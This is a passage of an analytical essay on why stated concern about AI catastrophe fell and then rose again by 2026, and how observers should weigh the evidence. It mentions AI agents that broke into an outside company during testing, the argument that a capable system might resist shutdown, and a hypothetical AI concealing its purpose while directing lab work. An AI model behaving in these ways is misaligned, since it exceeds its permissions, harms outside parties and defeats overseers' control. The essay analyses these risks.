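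GPT-5 can't have started the decline, because the veto, the revoked order and the Paris summit all came before it. A change of government and the wish to stay ahead of China explain the policy changes better, and neither is evidence about the risk. GPT-5 was some evidence that very capable AI was further off than enthusiasts had claimed, but like GPT-4 it provided little evidence about whether people could control such AI.

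The median risk estimate in AI Impacts' anonymous survey of researchers rose during the same period. Most of the people who lost interest had relied on others' judgement in 2023 and had little evidence of their own to sustain their earlier view.

### The return in 2026

People inside AI companies had begun issuing warnings again before the public noticed. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter that said "the world is in peril" (Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*). In June, Anthropic asked for the world to have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

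In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into an outside company. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, which Shapira lists as *Pacing the Frontier* in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied within minutes that he agreed, and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?*, 2026). Two days later Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers,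 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed.

Alarm among safety researchers kept growing. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three people who had become much more worried. Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to start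 improving itself explosively in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence, taken at face value, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year.

When users of two AI-risk forums were asked in 2022 whose timelines they relied on, they also named those three most often, apart from themselves. Christiano and Cotra are married. The agreement among the three deserves attention, but an onlooker who treats it as three separate findings overstates the evidence.

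### Hidden judgements or copying?

Coxon's message was not new, and what he wrote does not easily explain its reach. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog, reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Sharma's post had reached about one million views, and Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about six million. Lee's avalanche model predicts that a small trigger will have a huge effect when many people are holding something back.

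Some AI company staff were already concerned before the concern became public. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who told colleagues in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was now public. Staff at several companies had been meeting since July to discuss whether they could control what they were building. Hubinger's quick response also suggests he had formed his estimate before reading Coxon's post.

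However, the statements made public in September were mostly opinion, whereas an informational avalanche releases private evidence. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). Anyone who assumed he left because of something he discovered there misread him.

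The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the episode a preference cascade, in which people who had hidden their views speak up once others do. That description fits Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for the press, but it fits the most prominent speakers less well, because they had been giving alarming figures for years. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, and Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25% in 2025. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Hinton's own public estimate had long been 10–20%.

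Several of them had changed their view of how soon trouble would come, and they gave reasons. Amodei cited the July break-in and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that the unnamed head of one laboratory said at a conference in October that the break-in had substantially increased his fear of losing control. These people seem to have responded to new evidence, and the warnings of June and July show that the shift had started before Coxon resigned.

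Copying is more likely in the later statements. At the end of September, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a recorded testimonial that the chance of extinction was at least 10% (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). He may well have reached that figure years earlier, but 10% is a round number that had been circulating for three weeks, so his repeating it adds little evidence. The other chief executives' support for Amodei is even weaker evidence. A company loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, so each had a reason to endorse a joint slowdown whatever he thought of the risk.

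The replies from colleagues did add some information, because they made the warnings harder to dismiss as marketing. Suppose an onlooker starts at even odds that the danger is serious and treats an honest insider's warning as right 70% of the time. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the warning is marketing, which she would hear whether or not the danger was real, her estimate should rise only to 57%. If she is convinced that the insider is sincere, it should rise to 70%. But *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* points out that sincere people can still be wrong.

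Speaking out also remained risky. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, and critics accused it of punishing whistleblowers (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). If the dismissals lead others to keep quiet, stated concern could fall without anyone becoming less worried.

### A check against steadier opinion

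In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr published the median answers.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Interpolating between the experts' figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 0.8% by 2036. Hubinger's estimate for roughly the same period is more than twelve times as high and is for a much worse event. People who work on AI safety inside the companies may know more than other experts, or the job may attract people who were already worried. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that those closest to the technology tend to become more concerned as they gain seniority (Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*). This could be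 because they learn more, or because they spend years among worried colleagues.

The superforecasters' view looks stable. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, their median for an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 was about 2.1%. It hardly changed over the next three years, as alarm rose and faded and the technology advanced rapidly, though the two panels weren't identical. The 2026 poll took place before the July break-in and the events that followed. If the institute asks the same people again and their answers for 2030 have barely changed, most of the autumn's shift was in what people were willing to say. A jump to several percent would point to new evidence, or to forecasters following the headlines.

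Smaller polls can't settle this. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October, and 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems while another 15.7% wanted to suspend it (Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Together they make up the majority of about 55% that Sandle reported. Even if the sample had been random, that figure would have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. Cybernews also asked a different question from AI Impacts, so its poll doesn't show that support for a slowdown has grown. Only 20.4% named AI pursuing unintended goals as the greatest risk of the next decade, while 37.9% named misuse by people.

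### What should lower concern

How much a person's concern should fall after good news depends on their reasons for being concerned. The figures below use simple assumptions and are meant only to show rough sizes.

Some of the stated concern about AI catastrophe rests on documented incidents and measured capability. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) blames the break-ins on people who encouraged such behaviour and then stopped paying attention. If investigators confirmed this for the July case, and similar agents behaved well under proper supervision, that case should lose most of its value as evidence for concern. But several companies have reported such incidents, so one badly run test can't account for all of them.

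METR's finding is easier to overturn. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying that it could help competitors, and OpenAI soon found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Suppose the full data showed that AI was hardly speeding up research at Anthropic either, and this ruled out very rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants roughly doubled their estimates when asked to assume rapid progress. If q is the probability that they had given to rapid progress, ruling it out should multiply their original estimate by

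(1 − 2q) / (1 − q).

At q = 0.2 this is 0.75, so the experts' 5% estimate for the century would fall to about 3.8%. Fears about the next year or two should fall much further, because they depend almost entirely on rapid progress.

Missed deadlines will also test these fears, though some only weakly. If Christiano's "reasonable chance" of disaster within six months means 10%, he should expect six quiet months even if he is right. Someone who gave his view of the danger a 50% chance of being correct should lower that only to 47% after those months. Kokotajlo's forecast is firmer. If his account implies an 80% chance of explosive progress in 2027 and none occurs, someone who gave the account a 50% chance of being correct should lower that to 17%. The public may treat both as equally decisive refutations, much as officials treated GPT-5.

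Other concern rests on arguments, such as Bengio's that a capable system might resist being switched off. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions. If he is right, no single finding can refute them, but research can still weaken particular steps in the arguments. One recent claim is that individual neurons in AI models mostly have a single meaning that researchers can identify. Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter (thezvi, *AI #191*) that the first reactions were exaggerated but that the news should substantially lower estimates of how hard the problem is.

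Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks that four fifths of it comes from AI systems with dangerous goals nobody would notice in time. A proven method that caught half of those cases would lower her estimate to 6%. If she gave the method only a 50% chance of working on much more capable systems, 8% would be more reasonable.

Concern that rests on the word of eminent people is the most fragile. A minister who would otherwise put the risk at 2% might double the odds for each of five famous people who warn of it, which would bring him to 40%. If one of them publicly changes her mind, he should remove her doubling and then halve the odds for her new opinion, which takes him down to 14%. Learning that all five had relied on the same few arguments could lower his estimate even more. If their five opinions were worth only one and a half independent ones, his estimate should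 have been between 5% and 6% all along. People who had judged the arguments for themselves would have much less reason to change their estimates in either case, unless the person who changed her mind gave a new reason.

### Confidence that the risk is small

People can also dismiss a danger because others do. The technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that the mainstream had "largely written off" existential risk before September. Most people who shared that view had probably never studied the question, and many dropped it within weeks. But the view had survived the resignations of 2024 and February 2026, when a cascade based on little information might have collapsed if its followers were careful. By September people had also heard about the July break-in, so they weren't relying only on Coxon's word.

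Some sceptics do give reasons that others can check. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND studied extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that each would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles. These sceptics should be most worried by the disclosure of a controlled demonstration in which an AI system gets past those obstacles without anyone knowingly helping it, for instance by ordering materials and directing laboratory work while concealing the purpose. If such a result were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, a superforecaster who put the probability of catastrophe at 2.4% should raise it to about 7%, which is a large change but would still leave her thinking catastrophe unlikely.

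Steven Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any system has to learn about the world through slow observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones in the ordinary sense, and that they will eventually surpass people. If full data from Anthropic confirmed that AI had doubled the pace of research there, and the pace kept rising without more computing power or staff, experiments would look like less of a bottleneck than Pinker supposes.

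Confidence based on other people's confidence is as fragile as fear based on famous names. Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* describes a debate in which the commentator Prakash Narayanan put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero." His main argument was that competition would stop any one AI system from taking over, but he also said that four billion people and all economists agreed with him. Most of those people have never examined the question, so their agreement adds very little. He also expected events far more shocking than the July break-in and said they wouldn't change his mind. No evidence can move someone who starts at exactly zero, because multiplying zero odds by any number still gives zero.
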